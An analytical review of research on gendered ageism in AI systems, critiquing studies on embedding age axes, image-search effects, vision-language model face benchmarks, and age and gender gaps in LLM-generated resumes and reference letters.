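Guilbeault and colleagues support this reading with their finding that the scores significantly predict census ages. So the age axis probably carries some information about how old workers are. But the main text doesn't include the strength of the relationship, and even a weak one can be significant in a sample this large. The gender score also accounts for 76% of the variation in the age score (0.87 squared). Since the real share of women in a job is almost unrelated to its median age, any accurate information the age score carries about workers'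 ages probably lies in the other 24%. To settle this, one could test whether the age score predicts real ages once the gender score is held fixed.

The result also holds with a longer list of age words. The young pole grows to nine words, including "young", "youth", "baby" and "infant", and the old pole gains "elderly", "retired" and "parent". The correlation therefore does not depend on three arbitrary words per pole. The longer list does not test the angle, because similar words should produce a similar axis.

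It also doesn't settle what the axis measures. "Senior" is in both lists, and it can refer to rank as well as age. Among the article's highlighted examples, "intern" and "novice" are at the young, female end, while "chairman of the board" and "director of research" are at the old, male end. Those jobs differ in rank at least as much as in age. The young pole consists largely of words for children and teenagers, so text about women who look after children could make their jobs lean young without portraying the women as young. Text about a 60-year-old nanny, for example, would still often use the word "child".

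Some categories, such as "aunt", also have a gender by definition, and the word "chairman" contains "man". Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, criticise work on gender in language models for failing to separate such facts from bias. The article reports that its results hold after controlling for words' gender and age connotations, frequency and multiple meanings. These controls reduce this worry but not the worry about the angle.

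### A century of text

Researchers began using word embeddings to study stereotypes about a decade ago. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans describe this early work. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) used a gender direction to try to remove bias from embeddings, and Caliskan and colleagues (2017) showed that the positions of words in embeddings match the unconscious associations that psychologists measure with reaction times. Garg and colleagues (2018) tracked gender and ethnic stereotypes across a hundred years of text.

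*The Geometry of Culture* compared word embeddings with people's stated opinions. In its survey, 398 Americans rated 59 items, from steak to first names, on scales such as feminine to masculine. The gender ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the gender axis in embeddings trained on Google News. Across four sets of embeddings, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.60 for class and ranged from 0.17 to 0.70 for race. An age axis built in the same way may therefore not work as well as the gender axis.

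They also trained separate embeddings on US books from each decade of the twentieth century and measured the angle between the gender and class axes. Femininity was associated with high class until about 1950, but by the end of the century the axes were close to perpendicular, which means the association had nearly disappeared. "Journalist" moved from masculine to feminine over the same period, although men still held most jobs in journalism at the end of it. Embeddings record associations in text, which can change without a matching change in who does the work. An embedding association is also not a skew in the strict sense, because it doesn't measure how often anyone appears.

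Charlesworth and colleagues (2024) later developed a procedure for extracting intersectional stereotypes from word embeddings. These are stereotypes about combinations of groups, such as gender and race. Gendered ageism combines gender and age, and a single correlation between the two is a poor guide to it. If the gender and age scores both followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.87 would put only about 8% of categories in the quarter of the chart that is both more female and older than average, leaving researchers few categories from which to learn how text portrays older women.

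### What embeddings predict about behaviour

These associations matter for hiring only if they affect what models do. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no reliable correlation between bias measured in fixed word embeddings and bias in the older systems built with them. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of metric had mostly measured different biases. When they matched the words used in both, they found moderate to high correlations in some settings and little or none in others.

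Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison for chatbots in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 assign words such as "wedding" and "office" to names such as Julia and Ben, then make a related decision, such as who should lead a management workshop. They also measured bias from embeddings. Bias on the word-assignment task and bias in the embeddings had a correlation of 0.36 across prompts and 0.72 when averaged by category. The word-assignment task predicted GPT-4's decisions better than the embeddings did. The odds of a decision against the marginalised group were about 2.7 times as high at maximum bias on that task as at no bias.

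This comparison was somewhat unfair to embeddings because they came from a separate OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small. GPT-4 also did the word task and the decision in one prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second. The *Nature* study also used different models for its embeddings and its resumes. Its main embedding result comes from GPT-2 Large, and its resumes come from GPT-4o mini, released five years later.

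An assistant's answers depend on more than its stored word vectors. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some biases shrink when models reason before they answer, even though reasoning doesn't change those vectors. Similarity scores can also miss what a model has learned. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that in the Pythia models, cosine similarity separates synonyms from opposites slightly at the input and not at all in later layers. The information is still there, but researchers need a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to recover it.

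Editing the vectors gives stronger evidence than correlating them with behaviour. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline moved a word along one axis in Gemma 3 and then asked the model about another. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects were larger for axes that were closer to parallel, and in the smallest model they averaged about 10 percentage points for the closest pairs. If "female" and "young" are similarly aligned in a current assistant, a cue that moves a candidate towards "female" could also move her towards "young". The experiment tested only word associations, so it doesn't show that the effect would extend to a date of birth on a resume.

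*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) is more closely related to hiring. It used probes on four open models, including Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and found that a name alone activates internal representations of gender and race, which then influence the careers the models recommend. The same test for age would show whether a woman's name also activates a representation of youth.

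## How pictures of workers affect judgments by people and by vision models

Pictures can influence hiring in two ways. A recruiter who has seen many pictures of people in a job may form an idea of who does it before any application arrives. The person or vision-language model judging an application may also see a photograph of the applicant. Researchers have tested the first influence mainly on people and the second mainly on models.

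### Searching for pictures of a job

Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment in November 2023 to test whether search results change what people believe about workers' ages. They preregistered their hypotheses. They recruited 500 people from across the US, of whom 459 finished, and randomly assigned them to an image group or a control group. Each participant worked through 22 occupations drawn at random from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts, such as programmer, harpist and nurse practitioner.

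People in the image group searched Google Images for each occupation and uploaded one of the pictures. They then recorded the gender of the person in the picture and estimated the average age of people in the occupation. People in the control group searched for things such as apples and guitars and estimated the average age of people in an occupation they had not searched for. They also chose the gender more likely to do the job and gave an ideal age for a new hire.

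| Comparison of age estimates | Difference |
|---|---|
| Image group: after a woman's picture rather than a man's | 5.46 years lower |
| After a woman's picture, compared with the control group | 1.75 years lower |
| After a man's picture, compared with the control group | 0.64 years higher |
| Control group: jobs thought of as women's rather than men's | 2.15 years lower |
| Extra gap in the image group | 0.84 years |

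All five differences are statistically significant, but they are hard to reconcile. Estimates were 1.75 years below the control group's with a woman's picture and 0.64 years above it with a man's, so the two should be 2.39 years apart, not 5.46. The article describes the 5.46 years as a difference within occupations and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the larger figure still includes some differences between occupations. Participants probably uploaded more women for "fashion model" and more men for "chief executive officer", and chief executives are older. The analysis that controls for occupation and participant implies a gap of about three years in the image group (2.15 plus 0.84). For the same job, a woman's picture probably goes with an estimate two or three years lower than a man's, rather than five or six.

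### Who chose the picture

Participants were randomly assigned to see pictures of workers or not, but they chose which picture to upload. Someone who thinks of dancers as young women may upload a picture of a young woman and also estimate a low age, and might have given the same estimate without searching. The difference in age estimates between uploads of women and uploads of men therefore combines the effect of the picture with the beliefs that guided the choice. Controlling for the participant removes a general tendency to guess low, but not a belief about one occupation.

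The comparisons with the control group have the same problem. The control average includes everyone's estimate for "programmer", while the people who uploaded a female programmer selected themselves. Random assignment justifies comparing only the whole image group with the whole control group. If half of the uploaded pictures showed women (an invented share), the image group's average would be about 0.56 years below the control group's. This difference would be the causal effect of seeing pictures of workers on the average age estimate, and it is much smaller than any of the gaps between women and men.

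The 0.84-year figure is an attempt to subtract the beliefs people already held. The control group, which saw no pictures of workers, gave ages that were 2.15 years lower for jobs they associated with women. In the image group, this gap was 0.84 years larger, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 years. On this reading, people already held most of the stereotype, and the pictures made it about 40% stronger.

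Part of the 0.84 years could come from how the two groups classified jobs rather than from the pictures. Control participants classified each job by the gender they thought more likely to do it, whereas image participants classified it by the gender of the person in the picture they had uploaded. Someone who knows that most programmers are men may still upload a woman's picture because it appears near the top of the results.

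It is also unclear whether the gender or the apparent age of the person in the picture affected the estimate. Participants recorded the gender of the person in the picture they uploaded, but not how old that person looked. A woman's picture could lower the estimate because she is a woman or because she looks 28. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning pictures of women and men who look equally old. If the woman's picture still lowered the estimate, gender itself would be the cause. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be the age skew in the search results.

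### The ideal age for a new hire

The question about ideal ages is the part of the experiment closest to hiring. Across the 54 occupations, the ideal age was higher for jobs that the control group associated with men (*r* = 0.58) and for jobs for which the image group had uploaded more men (*r* = 0.45). Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that people prefer to hire younger women and older men.

These correlations compare jobs, so they support a narrower conclusion. A participant whose ideal fashion model is 25 and whose ideal chief executive is 50 adds to the correlation, even if they would want women and men in each job to be the same age. No participant gave separate ideal ages for a female and a male chief executive. Only the control group answered the question, so the correlations cannot show whether seeing pictures changed anyone's answer.

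People in the image group rated how willing they would be to hire the person in their picture, on a seven-point scale. The rating is a judgment of one person's competence, so it is closer to what a recruiter does. But participants had picked the candidate themselves, and the control group had no pictured candidate for comparison.

### Pictures compared with text

Guilbeault and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in an earlier experiment, from March 2022, although it concerns beliefs about gender rather than age. They randomly assigned 423 people to search Google Images for occupations, to search Google News for written descriptions of them, or to search for unrelated things. The experiment used the same 54 occupations. After each search, participants placed an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The main outcome was how strongly they associated occupations with a gender,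 regardless of which gender it was.

Associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either other group, and those two groups hardly differed. For the occupation "model", the average rating was −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after looking at pictures. This analysis compares whole groups, so the pictures that individuals chose cannot bias it, and the kind of search caused the difference.

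The uploaded pictures were 0.42 more strongly gendered than the uploaded texts, but beliefs moved only about a seventh as much. Much of the difference in the material arises because a news story can mention a doctor without revealing the doctor's gender, while a photograph rarely can. Similarly, a photograph always suggests a person's age, which a text often omits. Pictures might therefore affect beliefs about age more than text does, but neither experiment compared the two for age.

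The outcome also measures the strength of an association rather than its accuracy. Most fashion models may well be women, in which case a stronger association could be more accurate. Similarly, a lower estimate in the age experiment is not necessarily a worse one.

Some evidence suggests that the effect lasts. Participants also took a reaction-time test of whether they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger bias than the control group, both immediately and three days later. Its bias was not significantly stronger than the text group's in the immediate test. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive because such scores had varied between their studies.

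### Generated faces and the applicants beside them

Image generators add to the supply of pictures of workers. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the women in these generated pictures usually look younger than the men. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested how generated faces affect viewers, but for attractiveness rather than age.

The researchers first gave 27 image generators simple prompts that combined a sex, an occupation and a racial, ethnic or national group, such as a female Korean lawyer. No prompt mentioned looks. Americans then rated the attractiveness of a sample of these faces and of photographs of real people. Faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher on average than the photographs, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. This was true of both women and men.

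Automated measures of attractiveness were less consistent with one another, especially about gender. One scored generated women almost a standard deviation higher than generated men, while another scored them slightly lower. Averaged across the two main measures, 37% of the faces from prompts for women scored above the median professional fashion model, compared with 23% of all generated faces. The measures were more consistent about race, and Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces always ranked in the bottom three.

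Attractive faces may also tend to be young, and the audit doesn't separate attractiveness from age for women and men. Alvero and colleagues controlled for estimated age, along with other variables, only when they analysed racial differences. A recruiter who sees mostly generated images of women may therefore be seeing women who look unusually attractive, unusually young or both.

In the experiment, 570 Americans judged applicants for a job as a customer success associate. Twelve applicants had the same real photographs and qualifications for every participant. For another eight, the team randomly assigned each participant to see eight real faces, the same eight lightly retouched, or eight AI-generated ones. The team picked the generated faces for their high ratings, which averaged 5.75, compared with 2.99 for the real ones.

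The generated faces lowered the ratings of the twelve real applicants. Participants who saw them would have interviewed 72.5% of those applicants, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw only real, unretouched faces. Hireability ratings fell by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and trustworthiness ratings fell by 0.17. The retouched photographs had no such effect. Applicants with generated faces were rated slightly more hireable, by 0.16 points, than applicants with real faces in the same positions.

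Here the pictures were randomly assigned, so the drop is a causal effect of seeing this set of faces. It is less certain that attractiveness caused the drop, because the generated faces also looked more polished and differed in demographics. The effect is probably larger than ordinary generated images would produce, since the team chose faces near the top of the range. The evidence is only moderately strong, with p-values of 0.042 for hireability, 0.037 for interviews and 0.007 for trustworthiness.

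A drop of this kind matters most when applicants have to reach a fixed standard. If every real applicant loses 0.15 points, fewer pass, but their order stays the same. To produce gendered ageism, the generated faces would have to lower the ratings of older women more than those of other applicants. The only reported effect is the overall one on the twelve real applicants, so it is unclear whether this happened.

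The team also considered running the same task on AI models. In a small pilot, the models could describe the pictures when asked but did not consistently use them when judging applicants, and the team did not continue. An audit with photographs may therefore find no bias simply because the model did not use the picture.

### Asking models about strangers' faces

Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, tested how vision-language models answer when questions direct them to a face. They showed eight models 1,505 photographs of adults aged 25 to 65 and asked the same 69 questions about each, covering hiring, law and healthcare. They kept the wording and the order of the answer options fixed, so the questions cannot explain differences between groups, but anything that differs between the photographs still could, because each shows a different person.

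Fifteen of the 21 multiple-choice questions about hiring include facts in the candidate's favour. In one, for example, the candidate has enough experience and qualifications for the role, and the choice is whether to invite them to an interview. The sound answer is yes, whatever the person looks like. The other six are about something no face can reveal, such as whether someone in aviation is a pilot or a flight attendant, so the sound answer is "Cannot tell".

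The main measure is the rate of adverse answers, such as refusing an interview. In the hiring questions, the largest difference between groups, averaged across the eight models, was 2.2 percentage points for gender and 1.6 points for age. The published averages don't show which age group did worst. Khazaie and colleagues give separate hiring rates for men and women for two models, and both models favoured women. Qwen2.5-VL gave adverse answers for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women, and Qwen3-VL for 1.4% of men and 0.3% of women.

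The benchmark's design makes small gaps likely. Of the 17 questions that count towards the hiring gap, 15 come with good evidence for the candidate, so a competent model answers yes for nearly everyone. The benchmark tests whether a face can override stated qualifications, but not how a face affects the choice between two similarly qualified applicants, which is when a recruiter has the most discretion.

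Models guessed more often on the questions about a person's likely role, naming a role 30% of the time instead of answering that they could not tell. The benchmark compares how often models name a role for each group, but not which role they name. A model that called every woman a flight attendant and every man a pilot would therefore have a gap of zero. One of these questions asks whether a person in academia is a student or a professor. Counting those answers by age and gender would directly test whether a woman has to look older than a man before a model calls her a professor.

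The models also wrote free-text answers, such as a recruiter's note on a candidate, and another AI system checked these for bias based on appearance. In hiring, it flagged 15.8% of the answers about people under 30 and 21.5% of those about people aged 60 and over. It flagged 18.6% of the answers about men and 15.1% of those about women. A higher rate does not necessarily mean worse treatment, because a flagged description could be flattering or unflattering.

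### Age and gender in unmatched photographs

The photographs come from UTK, the web collection in which women are on average about five years younger than men. Khazaie and colleagues report results for gender and for age, but not for the two together. With such a collection, an effect of age can look like an effect of gender. The following invented figures show how:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
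| Share of photographs showing people under 40 | 60% | 40% |
| Rejection rate under 40 | 2% | 2% |
| Rejection rate at 40 and over | 6% | 6% |
| Overall rejection rate | 3.6% | 4.4% |

This model treats women and men of the same age identically, but comparing only the overall rates would make it appear to favour women by 0.8 points. Such a comparison can also hide a real bias. If the model rejected women 0.8 points more often than men in both age groups, women's overall rejection rate would rise to 4.4%, the same as men's.

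Khazaie and colleagues drew a tenth of the eligible photographs, stratified by age, gender and race. Stratifying made sure that every group appeared, but it did not balance the groups. The sample has 855 men and 650 women, and only 110 people aged 60 or over. Because the sample keeps the proportions of its source, it also keeps any age difference between women and men.

A simple correction is to compare women and men within narrow age bands and then average the differences. In the example, this gives a gap of zero. In the real sample, the comparison would be imprecise for the oldest group, which has only about 48 women if their share of that group matches their share of the whole sample. The study gives no confidence intervals and lists the analysis of combined groups as future work.

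Age is unlikely to explain all of the gender gap in the two Qwen models. Given the shares in the table, age alone could make the men's rejection rate at most 1.5 times the women's, and only if the model never rejected anyone under 40. The observed rates for men were more than four times the women's. Age could produce that gap only if nearly all the rejections fell in an age group that was overwhelmingly male.

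Even photographs matched for age would differ in expression, lighting, pose and visible clothing. An auditor who tried to match these too would soon run out of pairs.

### Editing only the face

Editing a single photograph avoids the need to find pairs. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations, including cooks, nurses and chief executives. They used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each, a woman and a man from each of five racial groups. They instructed the editor to change only the face and to keep the background, clothes, pose, expression and approximate age. They found that the pictures changed about six times as much inside the face area as outside it.

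Controlling the scene seems to reduce apparent gender bias a great deal. The team compared their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with those from VisBias, an earlier benchmark that uses ordinary photographs, by measuring how far the answers for each gender departed from the answers for everyone. With the edited photographs, this departure was 44% smaller for women and 59% smaller for men when the model guessed salaries, and about 80–90% smaller when it guessed education. Other differences between the two collections may explain some of the reduction, but the result suggests that much of the apparent gender bias with ordinary photographs comes from what surrounds the face.

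The remaining effects depended heavily on the task. In one task, models had to choose between two versions of the same photograph. They tended to choose the man as the higher earner and the woman as the person they would rather ask for directions. GPT-5 and Gemini also tended to choose the man as better educated, but this pattern was weaker and more mixed in Llama and Qwen. Black women were often the least likely to be chosen as the higher earner.

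These choices are weak evidence of how a model would treat an applicant. The prompt instructed models to approximate how people in society might judge by appearance, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". A model that has learned the stereotype and follows the instruction will reproduce it. Forcing a choice also turns a slight lean into a clear preference, because the model cannot answer that the two people look equally well paid.

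In another task, models were given one photograph and chose a salary bracket or a level of education, with no instruction to imitate society. All four models with usable answers assigned higher salaries on average to the male versions, and GPT-5 had the largest gap. For education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women and Qwen favoured men.

The bracket results are less certain than they look, because they rest on only 48 original photographs. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled those photographs, the confidence interval for the average gender gap excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question. The interval for a second measure, the distance between the distributions of answers, excluded zero in all eight. This adds little evidence, because that distance can never be negative and random variation alone makes it positive.

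The last task most resembles a real decision. Models received an occupation, a short biography without a name or gendered pronouns, and one of the edited photographs, and recommended a salary. The team paired each photograph with 50 biographies for its occupation, for a total of 24,000 cases. Across all occupations, the gender of the face had no significant effect on the salary recommended by Llama (*p* = 0.13), GPT-5 (*p* = 0.35) or Gemini (*p* = 0.08). Three of the 18 combinations of model and occupation had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

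So gender had a clear effect when models had only faces to compare, and little detectable effect on average when they also had a biography. We would expect this if models use gender to fill in missing information, as employers do in Phelps's formula. But the tasks also differ in wording and answer format, which could also explain the result. A better test would keep the salary question the same and vary only the length of the biography.

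### Apparent age in the edited faces

The photo edits may have changed how old people looked, which matters especially for gendered ageism. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not check for it. They did check whether the edits had changed people's expressions, and found a change in 12.1% of the images. They also checked whether a mismatch between an edited face and an unedited body could explain the salary gap. When the gender of the face matched the body, the gap was only about an eighth smaller than in the full set.

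There is good reason to suspect that they did, because the generators that Chakraborty and colleagues tested made women look younger even in matched pictures. An image editor could do the same when it turns a man's face into a woman's, despite an instruction to preserve age.

Part of the salary gap would then be mediated by apparent age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the female versions look four years younger and that a model adds $1,000 to its salary guess for each year of apparent age. Its guesses for the women would be $4,000 lower even if gender had no direct effect on them. Asking people to estimate the ages of the 480 faces would show whether the edits introduced a difference in apparent age.

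The same method could also test for gendered ageism directly. Researchers could edit each photograph to show a woman and a man at 30, 45 and 60, have people confirm the apparent ages, and attach the same biography to all six versions. If a model's recommended salary fell between ages 45 and 60 by $2,000 for the man and $6,000 for the woman, the extra $4,000 would be a penalty that depends on age and gender together.

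## Resumes and references written by language models

A language model can give an applicant an age without seeing a face. Someone who asks for a resume for "Allison Baker, financial analyst" supplies only a name and an occupation, so the model has to make up a birth date, a university, a graduation date, employers, years of experience and skills. A reference letter leaves even more open, because it is mostly praise and the model has to choose which qualities to praise.

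A learned association can enter at each of these points. The model writes a little text at a time and gives every possible continuation a probability. When it reaches the birth year, it picks from several plausible years, and the name earlier in the text can make some of them more likely. Suppose it wrote only 1985 or 1990. If it wrote 1990 for half of the men and 82% of the women, the women would be 1.6 years younger on average, although no single resume would look odd.

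Each detail the model writes also limits what it can plausibly write next. An applicant born in 1990 is unlikely to have graduated before 2010 or to have thirty years of experience in 2024. A model that associates women with youth could therefore give them later graduation dates and shorter careers, even if it doesn't separately associate women with inexperience.

When an applicant pastes in a real work history and asks for better wording, the model has far less to invent. The dates and employers are fixed, and the model controls only the phrasing, the emphasis and whatever the applicant left out. Findings about invented careers may not apply here, and all the evidence on age comes from invented careers.

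### Birth dates for invented applicants

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write resumes for the 54 occupations from their image-search experiments. It wrote 20 resumes for each combination of occupation and name, with 16 names per gender, for a total of 34,560. The women in these resumes were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience.

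The gaps in graduation date and experience may largely follow from the gap in age. The prompt listed the birth date first, then the graduation date, then the years of experience. If the resumes kept that order, the model had already set the applicant's age when it wrote the rest. Applicants who are 1.6 years younger would normally have graduated about 1.6 years later and have up to 1.6 years less experience. The observed gaps are smaller, so there is no sign that the model gave women less experience than their lower age implies. Giving every applicant the same birth date in the prompt would test this directly.

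The age gap is smaller than the one in Google's pictures, but neither gap exists in the US workforce as a whole. The article doesn't compare the experience gap with workforce data. If working women have somewhat less experience than men of the same age, for example because more of them take time out to raise children, some gap in experience would be accurate.

The team also ran two control conditions. In one, the prompt asked for a resume for "someone applying" for the job and gave no name or gender. With this baseline, the team could check whether the gap came only from the model making men older. Compared with the baseline, women's names made applicants younger and less experienced, and men's names made them older and more experienced. The baseline is not strictly neutral, though, since the model may have written some of these resumes as if for a man or a woman without stating it.

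The other control tested whether the names caused the age gap. The researchers had matched the names on perceived age, but such matching is never perfect, and if the women's names sounded younger, the gap would reflect the names rather than gender. They therefore gave no name and asked the model to state the applicant's gender itself. The applicants it made male were 1.3 years older than those it made female in the same occupation and had graduated 1.2 years earlier, so the age gap doesn't depend on the chosen names.

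This second comparison is weaker in one respect, because the model chose the gender as well as the age. Some other feature of the imagined applicant, such as seniority, could have influenced both. The prompt asked for gender before birth date, which makes it more likely that the model chose gender first, but only the experiment with names set gender independently of the model.

Neither control removes the request for a date of birth, which American resumes normally leave out, so the experiment can't show whether the model would give women shorter careers when nobody asks about age.

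The exact size of the 1.6-year gap is also hard to interpret. The regression controls for the applicant's name as well as the occupation, but each name belongs to only one gender. If every name has its own term, the regression can't estimate a separate effect of gender. Standard software then typically drops one of the names, and the "gender" gap becomes the difference between one woman's name and one man's. The article doesn't explain how the regression avoided this problem. The estimate is also less precise than one would expect if it used all 32 names. Its standard error is about 0.08 years, the same as in the control where the model chose the gender, even though that control had only about a fourteenth as many resumes.

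Averaging the ages for each gender in the published data would resolve this. The finding that women's resumes skew young would probably hold, since the control without names shows a similar gap.

The figures are for GPT-4o mini in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment on a later model, so it's unclear whether current assistants show the same gap.

### Resumes from a name alone

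Guilbeault and colleagues used names and adapted prompts from *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment on GPT-3.5. The earlier prompt included a name and the fact that the person was applying for a position in the United States, but it did not specify the job, so the model had to generate an occupation too. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues generated ten resumes for each of the 32 names and coded all 320 by hand.

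The women's resumes had about 16 months less work experience than the men's (*p* = 0.022). The researchers rated each job from 0, for jobs that need no college degree, to 3, for senior jobs and jobs that need a graduate degree. Women's jobs averaged about half a point lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.071). Both patterns held for Black, Hispanic and white names but not for Asian ones.

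Armstrong and colleagues treated the names as a sample from a larger population, which avoids the problem in the later regression. Their estimate concerns women's and men's names in general, and its uncertainty reflects the small sample of 16 names for each gender.

The missing job title makes the 16 months harder to interpret. The model put most of the engineering and computing jobs on men's resumes and most of the administrative, business and retail jobs on women's. If careers in these fields differ in length, some of the gap in experience comes from the choice of field. The *Nature* experiment fixed the occupation and still found a gap, so field can't be the whole explanation. The GPT-3.5 prompt asked for neither age nor total experience, so the *Nature* result probably didn't arise only because its prompt drew attention to age. The two studies support each other well here, although they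 used the same names and both tested OpenAI models.

Armstrong and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 12 months no more often on women's resumes than on men's, which counts against the simpler explanation that the model gave women career breaks for children. Nine-month gaps were common for everyone, but nearly 90% of all gaps fell between internships.

Internships were common because GPT-3.5 mostly wrote resumes for young people. About 94% of the resumes listed an internship, and every applicant had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Every graduation year fell between 2010 and 2022, so an applicant who finished college at the usual age would have been in their mid-thirties at most. The model left out older applicants of both genders, so its resumes can't show how it would portray an older woman's career.

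### Reference letters and agency

Earlier studies of reference letters written by people found that they tend to describe men in agentic terms, as leaders who take initiative and influence others, and women in communal terms, as helpful and pleasant to work with. Communal language is close to what psychologists call warmth. Agentic language is related to competence but narrower, since a skilled technician can be competent without leading anyone.

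Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, looked for the same pattern in letters from ChatGPT. They first used short prompts that gave a name, gender, age and occupation, such as Kelly, a 20-year-old female student. Two names (Kelly and Joseph), five ages and twelve occupations produced 120 letters. They then counted words from lists for different traits and calculated an odds ratio for each list. A ratio above 1 means the words were more likely to appear in Joseph's letters, and a ratio below 1 means they were more likely to appear in Kelly's.

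| Kind of word | Odds ratio, Joseph to Kelly |
|---|---|
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout (exceptional praise) | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

The letters differed more in the type of praise than in its strength. Joseph's letters had 18% higher odds of agentic words but only 6% higher odds of words that mark someone as outstanding. Wan and colleagues used only one name for each gender, did not test these differences for statistical significance, and call this part of their work preliminary.

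In their larger experiment, they gave the models career details from Wikipedia biographies of actors, comedians, writers and other public figures. They made a female and a male version of each biography and asked for a letter based on each version. ChatGPT produced 6,028 letters, and Alpaca, an early open model, produced 4,228 usable ones. Software classified every sentence as agentic or communal, formal or informal, and positive or negative.

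Both models used a larger share of agentic sentences in letters for men than in letters for women. Wan and colleagues report test statistics rather than the size of the gap, but with equal numbers of women and men, these imply a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca. ChatGPT's letters for men were also more positive, by about 0.15 standard deviations, while the difference in formality was too small to be sure of. These modest gaps arose even though the women and men had the same careers.

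The agency classifier learned from examples that ChatGPT wrote, which is a possible flaw. If those examples paired "he" with leadership more often than "she", the classifier could rate two sentences differently even when only the pronoun differs. The researchers could check this by swapping the names and pronouns in the finished letters and classifying them again.

Wan and colleagues also argue that the bias grows when a model makes things up. They used another model to find sentences that the biography did not support, treated these as invented, and compared them with the full letters. In ChatGPT's letters, the invented sentences about women were less agentic than the full letters, and those about men were more positive and more formal.

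ChatGPT's invented sentences were less agentic, more positive and more formal for both women and men, so the tests don't support the reading that invention widens the gap between the genders. The tests were one-sided and looked for lower values in the invented text for women and higher values for men. The predictions failed for agency in men and for positivity and formality in women, with p-values of 0.99 or 1.00. Values that close to 1 in a one-sided test mean that the difference went clearly in the other direction.

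The most likely explanation is that the invented sentences contain more general praise, while the supported ones contain more career facts. Testing whether invention widens the gender gap would require comparing the invented sentences about women with those about men.

### Age in generated references

The short prompts in the same study gave applicants ages of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, so the study comes closest to testing gendered ageism in references. However, the published results combine all the ages. Splitting them by age would leave only 12 letters for each gender at each age, too few for reliable word counts. No other test of age in generated references appears to exist.

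If reference letters resembled the personality descriptions that Hong and Choi collected from GPT-4o, which portrayed older people as relatively warm but less competent, an older woman could receive communal praise because of both her gender and her age. The two effects might simply add up, or the combination might have an effect of its own.

A test would need only a fixed set of undated biographies, each assigned to a woman and a man at both 35 and 60. If the share of agentic sentences fell more with age for women than for men, the difference would be a penalty specific to older women.

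### GPT-5 and the choice of adjectives

*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a narrower task. The study asked it to act as a career adviser for 24 fictitious Italian graduates, half of them women. Each profile stated a gender, an age under 35, a broad field and whether the person was junior or senior. The model suggested a job and an industry and chose three adjectives to describe the person. Three runs per profile produced 72 answers.

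The suggested jobs and industries did not differ significantly by gender (*p* = 0.27 and 0.38), but the adjectives did (*p* = 0.002). Relational and emotional adjectives, such as "empathetic" and "supportive", appeared 27 times for women and 11 times for men. Leadership adjectives, such as "ambitious", appeared 13 times for women and 25 times for men. Practical adjectives, such as "experienced" and "responsible", appeared 21 times for women and 37 times for men, although both genders had the same mix of junior and senior profiles.

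With only 36 answers for each gender, the study could have missed a moderate gender difference in the suggested jobs. For instance, the model suggested human resources jobs to five women and one man, which could be chance or a real difference. The result for adjectives is also less certain than its p-value implies, because the adjectives came in groups of three from repeated runs on the same profiles and so are not independent.

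The finding fits the one from ChatGPT's reference letters two years earlier. In both cases, gender changed the words used to describe a person more clearly than it changed the facts of their career. The prompt gave GPT-5 the applicant's age, and no applicant was over 35, so the study cannot show whether the age gap in GPT-4o mini's resumes has disappeared or how GPT-5 describes older women.

### Filling the gaps in a real profile

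A model may also receive an incomplete profile and fill in the rest, a task between inventing a whole career and rewording a complete one. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, using 30 real profiles from a German job-matching company. The profiles contained skills and preferences but no names, ages or genders. The researchers combined each profile with 40 names, half of them women's. They then told GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of the open model Qwen 3 to write the resumes, making realistic assumptions where details were missing.

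Every applicant was 40 years old and had a first name that was common in 1985. An age gap like the one in the *Nature* study therefore could not arise, and any trace of gender had to come from elsewhere in the resume.

The team then anonymised the profiles as an employer might, deleting names and personal details and replacing gendered German job titles with a shared form, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the remaining words whether the original name had been a woman's or a man's. They tested it on profiles it had not seen, so it could not succeed by memorising particular careers.

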